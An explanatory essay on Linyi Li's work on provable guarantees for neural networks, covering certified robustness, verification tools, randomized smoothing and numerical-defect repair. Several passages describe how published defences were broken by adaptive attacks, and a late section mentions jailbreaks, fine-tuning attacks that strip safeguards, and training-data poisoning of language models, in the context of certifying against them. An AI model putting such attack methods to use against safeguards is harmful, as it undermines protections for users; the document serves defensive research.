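# Linyi Li on provable guarantees as a basis for trustworthy AI

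## Why Li wants guarantees and not only tests

Linyi Li is a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University in Canada who works on ways to prove that neural networks behave as intended. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which are adjusted automatically during training on example data. Nobody can tell from the weights how the network will treat a new input, so developers rely mostly on testing. Li argues that passing tests is not enough, especially in uses such as autonomous driving, and that AI systems should carry mathematical guarantees of their behaviour. He calls computing such a guarantee "certification", which means showing that a system keeps a stated property for every input in a stated set.

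Li received his doctorate from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in 2023, advised by Bo Li and Tao Xie. From August 2023 to August 2024, he worked on training data and evaluation for large language models as a senior research scientist at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, according to his December 2024 curriculum vitae. His homepage, last updated in August 2026, lists his unit as ByteDance Seed. He has been an assistant professor at Simon Fraser University since August 2024.

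Li is also known for his part in α,β-CROWN, a program that tries to prove properties of neural networks. In *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) list him and Huan Zhang as leaders of the α,β-CROWN team, which came first of seven. The organisers gave 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and took away 150 for a wrong result. Other members of the project share Li's view of testing. In their slides for *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues write that testing isn't enough and that safety needs formal proofs. They also list wins for the program in every year from 2021 to 2025.

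### The argument from failed attacks

Li's argument starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no relevant difference, but that the network now gets wrong. In *Research Statement*, Li mentions small stickers on road signs and a rotated camera, either of which can mislead a self-driving car's software. The statement is undated, but Li wrote it in the year of the 2022 verification competition and listed papers already accepted for 2023, which places it in late 2022.

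Researchers look for adversarial examples with attacks, which are search procedures that try changes to an input until one fools the network. A successful attack proves that the network can be fooled, because anyone can check the failure. If an attack is unsuccessful, either the network has no such failure or the search was too weak to find it, and the test result looks the same in both cases. Li objects that the field built its defences on results of this kind. Developers changed a network until the known attacks failed and then presented it as robust, though they had shown only that those attacks failed. Li repeats the argument in almost the same words in his doctoral thesis, *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale* (2023).

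Li's main evidence is historical. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. The developers claimed their defences were robust even against an attacker with full access to the network, but offered no proof. Strong attacks of the time followed the gradient, a quantity computed from the network's internals that shows how to change each pixel to increase the error. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats. If the gradient is missing or misleading, the search stalls, even though adversarial examples still exist.

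Seven of the nine defences depended on this effect. Some passed the image through a filter that has no usable gradient. Others applied random transformations, so the gradient changed from one run to the next, or chained so many computations together that the gradient vanished or exploded. For a filter whose output stays close to its input, Athalye and his co-authors ran the image through the filter as usual but left the filter out when they computed the gradient. For random transformations, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, and for long chains they rewrote the problem in other variables. They broke six defences completely and one partially, within the limits on image changes that the original developers had set. Four of the seven, on their own, fell to 0% accuracy.

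The case study has limits as evidence for Li's view. It excludes two defences that came with provable claims, so it does not directly compare tested and certified systems. One of the nine defences, adversarial training, also held up well. In this method, the network learns from adversarial examples generated during training. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, and the new attacks did not refute its developers' claims. So a defence can succeed without a proof, but in early 2018 a reader of the published tests could not have told which of the nine would last.

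Better testing is one possible remedy for bad tests, and the field did improve its practice. Athalye and colleagues published a list of warning signs, such as random guessing finding adversarial examples that a gradient attack has missed, and adaptive attacks, designed against the particular defence under study, became standard. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more published defences whose developers had attempted adaptive attacks of their own. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate such attacks. This result arguably supports Li's case more than the one he cites, because the developers knew about the problem and still misjudged their own work.

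The difficulty has persisted. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against language models, says progress has been slow even on "toy" problems such as small changes to images, partly because of lax evaluation.

An attacker needs only one method that works, but a defender has to show that no method does, as Athalye and his co-authors also point out. Tests can never show that, however good they are. In *SoK*, a survey finalized in 2023, Li, Xie and Li (2020) give the "everlasting competition between attackers and defenders" as the motive for certification. A proof that covers every input in a set also covers any input in that set found by an attack nobody has invented yet.

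However, it ends the contest only inside that set. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the same cycle of broken defences and is nearly as critical of certified ones. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an input, but its guarantees typically cover only some of the changes too small for a person to notice, so an attacker can step outside the guarantee and still go unseen.

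Li still sees a use for attacks. In the survey, they give an upper limit on a network's true robustness, and certification gives a lower one. Suppose an attack fools a network on 60 of 100 test images, and a certifier proves 25 of the others safe. The network is then robust on between 25% and 40% of the images, with 15 images undecided.

### What a certificate states

The research statement defines certification for the simplest case, a network f that sorts inputs into classes. A certification method A receives the network, an input x and a number ε. It has to satisfy this condition:

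A(f, x, ε) = True ⇒ f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here δ is a change to the input, and ‖δ‖ₚ is its size under a chosen norm, which is a way of measuring size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance. The perturbation radius ε is the size of the largest change the guarantee covers. If the method outputs "true", no change up to that size alters the network's answer.

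Even a small radius covers a great many inputs. If every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image may move by up to 8 of its 256 levels, each of the 3,072 values can take up to 17 settings. That allows up to 17 to the power of 3,072 possible images, which is too many to test. Li (2025) nonetheless calls this a "toy" problem in the slides for his talk *Certified Trustworthiness in the era of Large Language Models*. He regards withstanding tiny changes as necessary for worst-case robustness, but a system that does so may still fail in other ways.

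The condition requires only that the answer stay the same, so a network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign throughout the set would pass. The survey and the thesis rule this out by comparing the answer with the true label. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly within the radius.

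The implication also holds in only one direction, so an output of "false" does not settle whether the property holds. Li notes in the thesis that a method that almost always outputs "false" would satisfy the definition but be useless. Tightness, meaning how close the proven guarantee comes to the system's true worst case, distinguishes a good method from a useless one.

Complete methods are at the top of that scale. They fail to certify an input only when a violation exists, while an incomplete method may also fail on a safe input. Li and colleagues explain the difference through the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its score for a rival class. The network is robust at an input if the smallest margin anywhere in the set is above zero for every rival. A complete method determines exactly whether this is true, while an incomplete method only proves a lower bound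 on the margin. If the smallest margin is 0.3, a method that proves a lower bound of 0.1 certifies the input, but a looser method that proves only −0.2 cannot, even though the network is robust there. Incomplete methods exist because the exact problem is NP-complete, and the known ways of solving it can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

Certification methods also differ in how reliable a "true" result is. A deterministic method never certifies an input that has an adversarial example within the radius, while a probabilistic method may do so with a probability of at most α, which the user sets in advance, for instance at 0.1%. This is the risk that random sampling produces a wrong certificate. A correct certificate covers every altered input within the radius, so the 0.1% is not a share of those inputs on which the network may fail.

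All of this assumes that the certifying software works as its designers intended, and sometimes it doesn't. Brix and colleagues record that during the 2023 competition, Li's team found an error in Marabou's entry, which finished second. On one group of networks, an optimisation package that Marabou used could report that no counterexample was possible where the organisers expected counterexamples to exist. Relying on a certificate therefore means trusting the certifier for some of what one would otherwise trust tests to show.

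### One scheme for several properties

Li claims that many forms of trustworthiness besides robustness have the same structure. In each case, one describes a set of allowed changes, picks a quantity that measures how badly the system does, and proves a limit on that quantity over the whole set. The set and the required limit together make up the specification, which states precisely what the certificate guarantees. The table follows the research statement, with details from the thesis.

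| Property | Set of allowed changes | Worst-case quantity to bound |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to small perturbations | All inputs within distance ε of the original | Change in the network's output |
| Robustness to semantic transformations | All rotations, scalings or similar changes within a range | Change in the network's output |
| Distributional fairness | All populations close to the training data in which the groups have equal base rates | Average error (expected loss) on the new population |
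| Numerical reliability | All valid inputs combined with all valid weights | How close internal values come to the limits of computer arithmetic |

A network that learns from biased data can score well on similar data by reproducing the bias. To certify fairness, Li therefore considers populations near the original one in which the outcome is equally common in every group, and asks how large the network's average error could become on any of them. If the limit on that error is low, the network can't be doing well only by reproducing the bias. The certificate covers whole populations, so it gives no assurance about any single person.

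Numerical reliability concerns crashes that occur when a step in a network receives a number it cannot handle, such as a negative number where the program takes a logarithm. The network then outputs an error code instead of a prediction. The certificate here covers all valid weights as well as all valid inputs, so it applies to every network with the same architecture, including those that nobody has trained yet.

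The scheme is useful in practice because researchers can adapt techniques from one property to another. Li's method for numerical reliability, for example, extends a way of computing bounds that researchers had until then used for robustness and closely related properties. But someone still has to specify which changes count and what to measure. For fairness, people can disagree about that choice, and even a strong proof cannot settle the disagreement. Someone who defines fairness as equal error rates between groups would learn little from a limit on average error.

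### How far Li takes the claim

Li's ambitions go well beyond image classifiers. In his late 2022 research statement, his "ultimate question" is whether people can build AI systems that are as certifiably trustworthy as humans on large, real-world tasks. In his 2023 thesis, he names "fully controllable AI" as the ultimate goal, meaning AI that learns while conforming perfectly to human specifications and safety constraints. He ends the thesis by warning, "Without certified trustworthiness, human is not ready for AI revolution," and adds that researchers have a responsibility to equip AI with certification.

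This claim goes far beyond what the argument from failed attacks can support. That argument shows why a test cannot prove that there are no failures in a set someone has already described. A conclusion about society's readiness for AI would also require showing that people can describe the failures that matter most and that proofs can cover systems of the relevant size. Li does not argue separately for this step in the thesis, and concedes in the same chapter that no certified method gives a full certificate of trustworthiness.

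By 2025 Li was arguing for guarantees partly in terms of measurement. In *Certified Trustworthiness in the Era of Large Language Models*, the abstract of his talk at that year's AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, he describes rigorous evaluation as a prerequisite for making systems more trustworthy. In the slides, he writes that trustworthiness matters for today's language models but also, "maybe more importantly", for human control once AI systems match or exceed people across most tasks (artificial general intelligence or superintelligence).

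His laboratory, TAI Lab, has adopted the same aim. On an undated page about its research, it gives its mission as promoting "fully Trustworthy and Aligned Artificial General Intelligence, with a focus on certifiability". It is more cautious on its front page, also undated, where it describes AI that is "reliably aligned with human values" and models that come with practical guarantees when in use. On both pages, the lab presents certification alongside research into how large models acquire their abilities and why they fail. This second area seems to be the more active one at present, since the three papers that Li announced in July 2026 deal with benchmarks for language models and with explaining what models do.

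## Certifying image classifiers: the trade-off between scale and tightness

Li developed most of his methods on image classifiers, where the main obstacle is a trade-off between tightness and scalability (how large a network and input a method can handle in feasible time). The exact problem is NP-complete, so complete methods become too slow on large networks. Incomplete methods solve an easier, relaxed problem, but often prove too little to certify anything.

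Approximating the radius within which a network is robust is also hard. Suppose a user needs only a fast method that always certifies at least a tenth of that radius. Li and colleagues cite a proof that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a tenth, or any other constant fraction, unless P = NP. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. However, the proof concerns the worst case over all possible networks. Methods can still do well on the networks people actually build, and this is where progress has been made.

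### White-box certification: bounds through the layers

White-box certification computes bounds through the network's layers and weights. The networks consist largely of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a tiny network might have one input x between −1 and 1 and the output f = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), where f is the margin between the correct class and a rival. The task is to prove that f stays above zero.

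The method that needs the least computation passes intervals through the network. Each ReLU term lies between 0 and 1, so f is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, and the proof fails. This bound is too low because the method treats both terms as if they could equal 1 at once, although ReLU(x) is 1 only at x = 1 and ReLU(−x) only at x = −1. Splitting the range at x = 0 gives the true minimum, because f equals 1.5 − x for positive x and 1.5 + x for negative x, and the minimum on each side is 0.5.

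Linear relaxation gives a lower bound of 0.5 on f without a split. It encloses each ReLU between straight lines. If a unit's input z lies between l and u, where l < 0 < u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). Here that gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x, so the two terms sum to at most 1 and f is at least 0.5.

The relaxation does not always work so well. The network g = 0.25 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) has two identical units that cancel out, so g is always 0.25. But the relaxation treats the units separately. At x = 0 it allows the first to output 0 and the second 0.5, so it proves only that g ≥ −0.25. In real networks, such errors grow from layer to layer. According to Li and colleagues, even the tightest relaxation that treats units one at a time usually certifies a radius 1.5 to 5 times smaller than a complete method, and it takes hours or days for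 a single CIFAR-10 image. In networks with more than ten layers, linear relaxations certify almost nothing.

Branch-and-bound turns relaxation into a complete method by adding splits. The program computes a lower and an upper bound on the smallest margin. A positive lower bound certifies the input, and an upper bound of zero or less shows that a violation exists. If neither holds, the program picks a ReLU unit whose input could be positive or negative and creates two subproblems, one with the unit on and one with it off. The unit is exactly linear in each subproblem, so the bounds tighten. The program continues until it has settled every branch. For g, one split is enough. In the worst case, though, the number of branches doubles with each undecided unit, so 30 such units can produce about a billion branches.

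α,β-CROWN is built on this procedure. The α stands for a step that tunes the enclosing lines to get the best bound, and the β for a way to use the on/off decisions inside the bound computation, all on graphics processors. By the survey's account, it can verify networks with up to 100,000 neurons (units) within several minutes if developers trained them to be easy to certify. Without such training, complete methods manage about 10,000 neurons in roughly six layers. The survey adds a warning that other researchers have fooled some complete verifiers by exploiting rounding errors in computer arithmetic.

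### What cutting planes add

Li's part in α,β-CROWN is GCP-CROWN, which he and his co-authors developed to reduce the number of splits. It adds cutting planes, which are linear constraints that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but that some impossible behaviours allowed by the relaxation violate. For g, one such constraint is that the second unit's output cannot exceed the first's. This rules out the combination of 0 and 0.5 and raises the bound to the true value of 0.25 without splitting.

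General-purpose optimisation software has long relied on cutting planes. In the thesis, Li reports that such software sometimes quickly solved cases on which the best specialised verifiers ran out of time. The verifiers' fast bound computation could not handle cutting planes that link units in different layers or refer to whether a unit is on or off. GCP-CROWN extends the computation to handle these cutting planes, which it takes from a general-purpose solver with the solver's own branching switched off. It solved every case in the oval20 benchmark, in under five seconds on average. On the harder oval21, it certified twice as many cases as the winner of the 2021 verification competition.

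α,β-CROWN still used these cutting planes when it won the 2025 competition, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) record in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Li is not on that year's team list. The team had added Clip-and-Verify, which discards parts of the input region that the program has already proved safe. On some problems about the stability of control systems, it cut problem size and running time by more than half.

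The largest network in the 2025 benchmarks had 138 million parameters, but some of the questions about it allowed a change to only one pixel. The classifiers for CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in 100 classes, had 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with language models, had at most 76,000. Their designers had reduced the number of layers because transformers are hard to verify, and the networks classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The questions about them covered changes of up to 1/255 per colour value.

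According to the running times in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), one entrant proved many of these transformer cases that no other entrant solved, taking about a second for each. The few cases that other entrants also solved took them between 10 and 55 seconds. This could be a large advance, but the benchmark is poorly suited to confirming it. Its designers removed most of the images on which an attack succeeds, so a program that wrongly answered "safe" would rarely be caught. Kaulen and colleagues reproduce the designers' warning about this.

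### Black-box certification: votes over noisy copies

For ImageNet, a standard collection of large photographs, the survey found that only randomized smoothing gave useful certificates. It is a black-box method, meaning it uses only the network's outputs. The user makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and takes the majority vote of the network's answers. The certificate applies to this voting system, not the original network.

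The method works because a small change to the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the votes can change. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the exact limit in 2019. If the top class has vote share pA and the runner-up has pB, the vote cannot change within this ℓ2 radius:

radius = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01. The two Φ⁻¹ values are about 2.33 and −2.33, so the radius is about 1.16.

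In practice, the user has to estimate the vote shares from samples. Li's experiments use 100,000 noisy copies per image and a confidence level of 99.9%. Even if the network labels every copy correctly, the user can conclude only that pA is at least about 99.993%, so the radius cannot exceed roughly 3.8σ. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to recognise.

A more serious limit appears when an attacker may change every pixel a little. If all d colour values in an image change by ε, the straight-line size of the change is ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius must be divided by √d to give an ℓ∞ radius. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, whose square root is about 388. The radius of 1.16 therefore shrinks to about 0.003, or 0.76/255, which is less than one brightness level. The same votes on a small CIFAR-10 image would give about 5.4/255. Several research groups have proved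 that methods relying only on vote shares under a single noise distribution cannot avoid this problem, which they call the curse of dimensionality.

### Getting round the dimensional barrier

Li's answer is double sampling randomized smoothing (DSRS). An ordinary certificate uses the vote share under only one kind of noise, so it has to hold for the least robust network with that vote share. The real network may be much more robust. DSRS also measures the vote share under a second kind of noise, which rules out many of the possible networks, so the certificate only has to hold for the least robust network that fits both measurements.

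To check a change δ, DSRS computes the lowest share of votes the correct class could receive at the altered image, given the two measured shares. If this minimum is above one half, the change is safe. The computation ranges over all possible classifiers, but Li proves that it is equivalent to a problem with only two unknowns. Solving it takes about three seconds per ImageNet image, after roughly 200 seconds of sampling.

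DSRS certifies an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d under certain conditions. The most demanding is that the network must, with probability one, classify the image correctly under a fixed share of Gaussian noise draws, those smallest in size (the smaller half, for example). The theorem also requires the vote to use a particular noise distribution, which puts more weight near the original image than an ordinary Gaussian does. The second distribution must be the same noise cut off beyond a certain distance. Finally, the number of dimensions d must be large enough.

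Because this radius grows with √d, dividing it by √d leaves an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ for any image size. For σ = 0.5, this is about 2.5/255, compared with 0.76/255 in the example above.

No finite sample can show that the probability of error is exactly zero, so the condition cannot be fully established. Li's simulations show that sampling error quickly suppresses the √d growth, although DSRS keeps some advantage. In tests on 1,000 ImageNet images with the same total number of samples, DSRS raised certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 2.0 from 13.7% to 18.7% for networks trained with simple noise, and from 19.1% to 22.6% for networks trained with a stronger method. Li concedes that ordinary Gaussian noise without DSRS does about as well or slightly better when combined with the strongest training methods.

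In his research statement, Li writes that DSRS refutes the common belief that black-box certification is intrinsically loose. The theorem shows that the barrier depends on how much information the certifier uses, but the gains he measured are a few percentage points, much less than one might expect from the theorem. In a 2024 follow-up, Youwei Shu and colleagues, including Li, studied other families of noise distributions and proved a better constant for the √d growth.

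### Rotations and brightness

A rotated photograph shows the same object but differs from the original in most pixels, so it lies far outside any small perturbation radius. Transformation-specific smoothing (TSS), another of Li's methods, certifies a wider specification that covers such changes. For a change in brightness, it adds the random noise to the size of the change, which is a single number, instead of to the separate pixels, so the image's 150,528 dimensions matter much less.

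Rotation needs a different treatment because it requires estimating pixel values between grid points, so rotating an image twice does not give quite the same result as rotating it once by the total angle. TSS therefore adds the noise to the pixels, as ordinary smoothing does. It divides the range of angles into tiny intervals, certifies sample angles, and bounds how much the image can change between them. On ImageNet, TSS reached over 30% certified accuracy for rotations within 30 degrees and 70.0% for brightness changes within 40%.

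These specifications are closer to what a car's camera might encounter. They are still narrow, since a certificate for rotation does not cover fog or a sticker on a road sign.

### Training networks that are easier to certify

Better certifiers help only if the network is robust, and normally trained networks usually are not. Even a robust network may be hard to certify. Certified training addresses both problems by producing models with stronger provable guarantees. For white-box methods, developers typically compute an upper bound on the network's worst error within the perturbation radius and adjust the weights to reduce that bound. For randomized smoothing, they train the network on noisy images.

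Training with tighter bounds does not always produce better networks. Interval bounds are the loosest of the common relaxations, yet training with them gives almost the best certified results. One conjecture is that tighter relaxations make the training objective less smooth, so small adjustments to the weights guide training less reliably. Certified training also fits a network to a particular certifier. A network trained for smoothing often does badly under linear relaxation, and vice versa, so a low certified score can reflect a poor match between network and certifier rather than a weak network.

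*CTBENCH* (2024), a software library and benchmark for deterministic certified training against ℓ∞ changes, examined how this training affects networks. It found that certified training reduces fragmentation of the loss, meaning that the error around an input breaks into fewer pieces. This should leave branch-and-bound with less to split. It also found that networks trained by different methods tend to make the same mistakes, so combining them may help less than hoped. The networks performed well on some kinds of image corruption.

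Certified accuracy depends heavily on the dataset. In the survey's leaderboard, which covers results published up to August 2022, the best certified accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was 93.2% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. That radius is close to the limit of what is possible, since at 0.5 an attacker can turn every image a uniform grey. On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 was only 40.06%, while the best defences without proofs kept more than 65% accuracy under strong attacks and ordinary networks exceeded 90% on unaltered images. On ImageNet, the best result at an ℓ2 radius of 2.0 was 30.4%.

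The 40% and 65% figures come from different networks, so the gap between them does not measure only how loose the certification is. Some of the gap may come from training that lowered the certified network's accuracy. Stronger attacks may also reduce the 65% figure, as they did for many earlier defences.

In his 2023 thesis, Li reports 40.39% for the same CIFAR-10 setting and 42.2% for the ImageNet one. Much of the jump on ImageNet probably comes from diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove noise. Researchers had begun using them to clean up the noisy copies before classification. Li notes that these models are large and increase the computation needed for each prediction.

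### The costs, and Li's remedy

In his research statement, Li lists slower predictions, slower training and worse performance on normal inputs as drawbacks of certified methods, and he describes them as understudied and as great barriers to real-world use. Randomized smoothing slows predictions the most, because each one requires many runs of the network. White-box certification doesn't slow the network's ordinary predictions, but certified accuracy only describes test images. Guaranteeing a car's prediction for a road sign it had just seen would require running the certifier on the spot, which can take minutes.

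Li suspects that better algorithms will not be enough, because learning purely from data may have inherent limits for complex tasks. He proposes building in knowledge of the task. He co-developed an approach called CARE, in which extra models recognise an object's attributes and the broader category it belongs to. Another neural network combines their predictions with the main classifier's and corrects errors caused by noise. For example, if the main classifier labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign, a model that recognises octagons could reveal the mistake. Li reports drastic improvements in certified robustness on tasks where such knowledge exists.

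He also wants certifiers to use this added structure. Current certifiers treat a network the same way regardless of how its developers built it, and he expects that knowledge of its reasoning components would allow tighter and more scalable bounds. But the extra models are also neural networks that noise or an attacker can mislead, so the certificate has to cover them too. The approach also depends on knowledge that someone can state, such as the standard shapes and colours of road signs, and many of the objects a car has to recognise have no such standards.

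## From neural network programs to language models and generated code

Li has also applied certification to the programs that define neural networks, where the failures are ordinary software defects. In 2023, he and four co-authors published RANUM, a tool that deals with numerical defects, which let a step in the network receive a number it cannot process.

### One faulty logarithm

RANUM detects possible defects, confirms that they can occur, and computes a fix. Li demonstrates this on a small program from a collection of real defects. The program multiplies two input numbers by a 2 × 2 table of weights and adds two further weights, called biases. A function called softmax turns the two resulting scores into probabilities. The program then takes the logarithm of each probability p and of 1 − p. The logarithm of zero is undefined. In exact arithmetic softmax never outputs zero, but a computer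 rounds a very small probability down to zero.

The first step is interval analysis, the same method of passing ranges through a network that researchers use on classifiers. The user states which inputs and weights are valid. If they all lie between −10 and 10, each score is the sum of two products between −100 and 100 and one bias, so it lies between −210 and 210. After rounding, softmax can output anything from 0 to 1 for such scores. Both logarithms could therefore receive zero as an input, so RANUM flags them.

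This could be a false alarm, because intervals can include combinations of values that never occur together. In the second step, RANUM searches for a real failure. It tries random inputs and weights, and if none causes a failure, it follows the gradient from the most promising combination. In the example, it finds weights of 5 and −5, biases of 0.9 and −0.9, and the input (10, −10). The scores are 100.9 and −100.9, so the second probability is about 10⁻⁸⁸, which the computer rounds to zero.

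But training might never produce those weights, so RANUM also constructs a training example that leads to them. If the weights start at 0.1 and −0.1, one training step on the input (5.635, −5.635) moves them to about 5 and −5, and the input (10, −10) then makes the program fail. RANUM finds such examples by adapting an attack that other researchers designed to reconstruct private training data from the weight updates the data causes.

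In the third step, RANUM computes a range to which the program should clip its values. The user chooses whether to clip at the inputs, at the weights, or just before the faulty step. RANUM starts from the full valid range, shifts it in the direction that reduces the problem, and narrows it by a tenth after each failed attempt. It stops when interval analysis shows that no invalid value can reach the logarithm. One fix in the example is to raise anything smaller than 10⁻³⁸ to 10⁻³⁸, whose natural logarithm is about −87.5. The fix is guaranteed for all valid inputs and weights because it has passed the same analysis that found the defect.

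In Li's terms, the first step is incomplete white-box certification, the second is an attack, and the third is a form of certified training. The attack filters out false alarms, so testing and proof support each other here.

### Results on real programs

Li tested RANUM on 63 real programs with 79 known numerical defects. It detected all 79, while the best earlier tool, DEBAR, detected 48. The defects DEBAR missed were in programs written with the popular library PyTorch, where the sequence of steps can depend on the data. DEBAR could not handle this. Every program had a known defect, so the detection rate does not measure false alarms.

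RANUM produced a complete failing test, including the training example, in 92.8% of runs. Random search succeeded in 82.2% of runs but took about 19 times as long on average. Its success rate suggests that many of these defects are easy to trigger when someone looks for them.

When RANUM could clip both weights and inputs, it found fixes for all 79 defects. It fixed 72 when limited to clipping weights and 37 when limited to clipping inputs. A company that releases a model can clip the weights, while its users can usually clip only their inputs, so Li suggests that fixes by the company may be more effective.

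He also compared RANUM's fixes with those of human developers in the 53 cases whose original code he could find on GitHub. Thirteen needed no fix, in some cases because the failure would require a divisor so close to zero that it hardly ever occurs. RANUM's fix was as good as or better than the developers' in 37 of the other 40:

| Li's rating of RANUM's fix | Cases |
|---|---|
| Better, or the developers had no fix | 30 |
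| Equivalent | 7 |
| Worse or impractical | 3 |

Some developers had used remedies such as a lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller. This may prevent the failure in practice but does not guarantee it. Li and a second researcher rated any fix that covers all valid inputs above one that does not, so such a remedy would rank lower even if it had always worked. In two of the three cases where RANUM did worse, the developers had added 10⁻⁶ to the logarithm's input. Their fix lets the gradient through, while RANUM's clipping blocks it for small values, which makes training harder. In the third case, RANUM confined some weights to a range narrower than 0.1, which would severely limit what the network could learn.

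RANUM's guarantee rules out numerical errors as long as inputs and weights stay within the stated ranges, but the network may still make wrong predictions. Its specification is easy to write, which is a large advantage over most other certification. Nobody has to decide what counts as a failure, because the definition of an operation such as the logarithm already determines which inputs are invalid.

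### From the network to the whole program

A network is usually one component of a larger program, so a guarantee for the network alone does not make the program safe. In his late 2022 research statement, Li plans to incorporate certified networks into two established methods for checking software. Static analysis infers facts about a program from its code without running it. Symbolic execution runs the program with symbols in place of numbers, collects the conditions at each branch, and uses a solver to check whether any input could lead to a failure.

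Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead, and an ordinary program divides by this distance to compute the braking force. Without any information about the network, the analyser has to treat zero as a possible estimate. With a certificate that the estimate is always at least half a metre, the analyser can rule out division by zero in the whole program without examining the network's weights.

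Li expects benefits in the other direction too, because conventional programs are usually easier to understand and certify than networks and so could strengthen the guarantee for the combined system. For example, a simple rule could override any steering command outside a safe range. He also wants to combine certification with software testing tools such as Pex, which uses symbolic execution to generate tests. He published on testing cloud interfaces as an undergraduate, and in 2020 he and his co-authors described a system that turns written test steps into executable tests. Li says the system is used to test the messaging app WeChat.

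For the plan to work, the analyser needs a property that holds for every input the program might pass to the network. A typical robustness certificate covers only small changes to one particular image, but a car's software will receive images that nobody has certified. RANUM avoids this difficulty because its guarantee covers the whole range of valid inputs, but most of Li's robustness certificates do not. No paper on his December 2024 curriculum vitae, or on his laboratory's publication list up to 2025, appears to carry out the full plan.

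### Why language models are harder

In his thesis, Li writes that language models and other generative models are hard to certify, even when people can identify the threats, because they are unbounded and discrete.

Discreteness matters because certification for images relies on small changes. A pixel can become slightly brighter, so a certificate can cover every change within a given radius. Words have no such scale. Deleting "not" is a small edit that reverses a sentence's meaning, while a complete paraphrase may preserve it. A certifier could bound small changes to the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words, but most points near a word's numbers don't correspond to any word, and a harmless rewording may lie far away.

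The outputs of language models are a further problem. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10¹¹⁷ possible responses of 25 tokens. Size alone would not prevent certification, since the set of slightly altered CIFAR-10 images is far larger, but the property to prove is harder to define for text. For images, it is a simple comparison of scores. Li wants to ensure that any generated content is "ethical, non-toxic, unbiased, and privacy-preserving", which he calls an open problem. Nobody has a formula that decides this for every possible text.

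Li nevertheless expects that further extensions of white-box bounds could address uncertain outputs, including whether the content of generative models is legal, because RANUM already extended these bounds beyond robustness. He doesn't describe how such a method would work.

Li returned to the subject in his 2025 AAAI talk. In the abstract, he mentions jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce harmful content despite its safety training, and fine-tuning attacks, which remove a model's safeguards by training it further. These threats would need different certificates, because a guarantee against jailbreaks would have to cover many prompts to one fixed model and would no longer apply once fine-tuning changed the weights. Li says he will end the talk by discussing how to scale certified methods to language models and presenting "some preliminary results", but he does not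 say in the abstract what the results are or which property they concern.

His published work since then has mostly been on other topics. Besides the talk, TAI Lab lists two papers for 2025, and neither title refers to language models. One paper certifies the robustness of multi-sensor systems to changes such as rotation. The other studies whether sparse transfer learning, which reuses part of an already trained network, improves certified robustness.

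The three papers he announced in July 2026 concern language models, but they are about benchmarks and explanation, not guarantees. One of them, *PR-XAI* (Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht, 2026), estimates how much each word of a text contributed to a model's output. It treats the links between words inside the model as a network and applies PageRank, an algorithm that Google's founders developed to rank web pages. On five text classification datasets and three model architectures, one version of the method did better than existing methods, especially on long texts. The method helps people understand a particular output but doesn't prove anything about other inputs.

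This work fits the strategy of TAI Lab, which is to find out why large models fail and then fix the problems "certifiably". Li's published papers on language models have so far focused mainly on finding out why they fail.

### What others have certified

Other researchers have obtained guarantees for generated text by choosing narrower properties. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) deals with poisoning, where an attacker tampers with a model's training data. The method splits the data into separate parts, called shards, and trains one language model on each. The models vote on the output. An altered training example affects only the model trained on its shard, so it can change at most one vote.

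Suppose 100 models vote on the next token, with 70 choosing one token and 20 choosing the runner-up. An attacker who controls 24 models could at most change the result to 46 against 44, so the first token still wins. With 25 models, the attacker could force a tie. The result is therefore guaranteed to hold no matter which 24 shards an attacker poisons or what the attacker puts in them. Li and his co-authors used the same idea in 2022 to certify systems that learn from recorded actions and rewards.

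The paper covers two properties. Stability means that poisoning cannot change the generated text, and the experiments certify it for responses of up to 25 tokens. Validity means that an attacker may be able to alter the wording but cannot make the models produce the harmful output, and the experiments cover up to 60 tokens. Both largely avoid Li's difficulty with the size of the output space, because the certificate depends on counting votes rather than examining every possible text.

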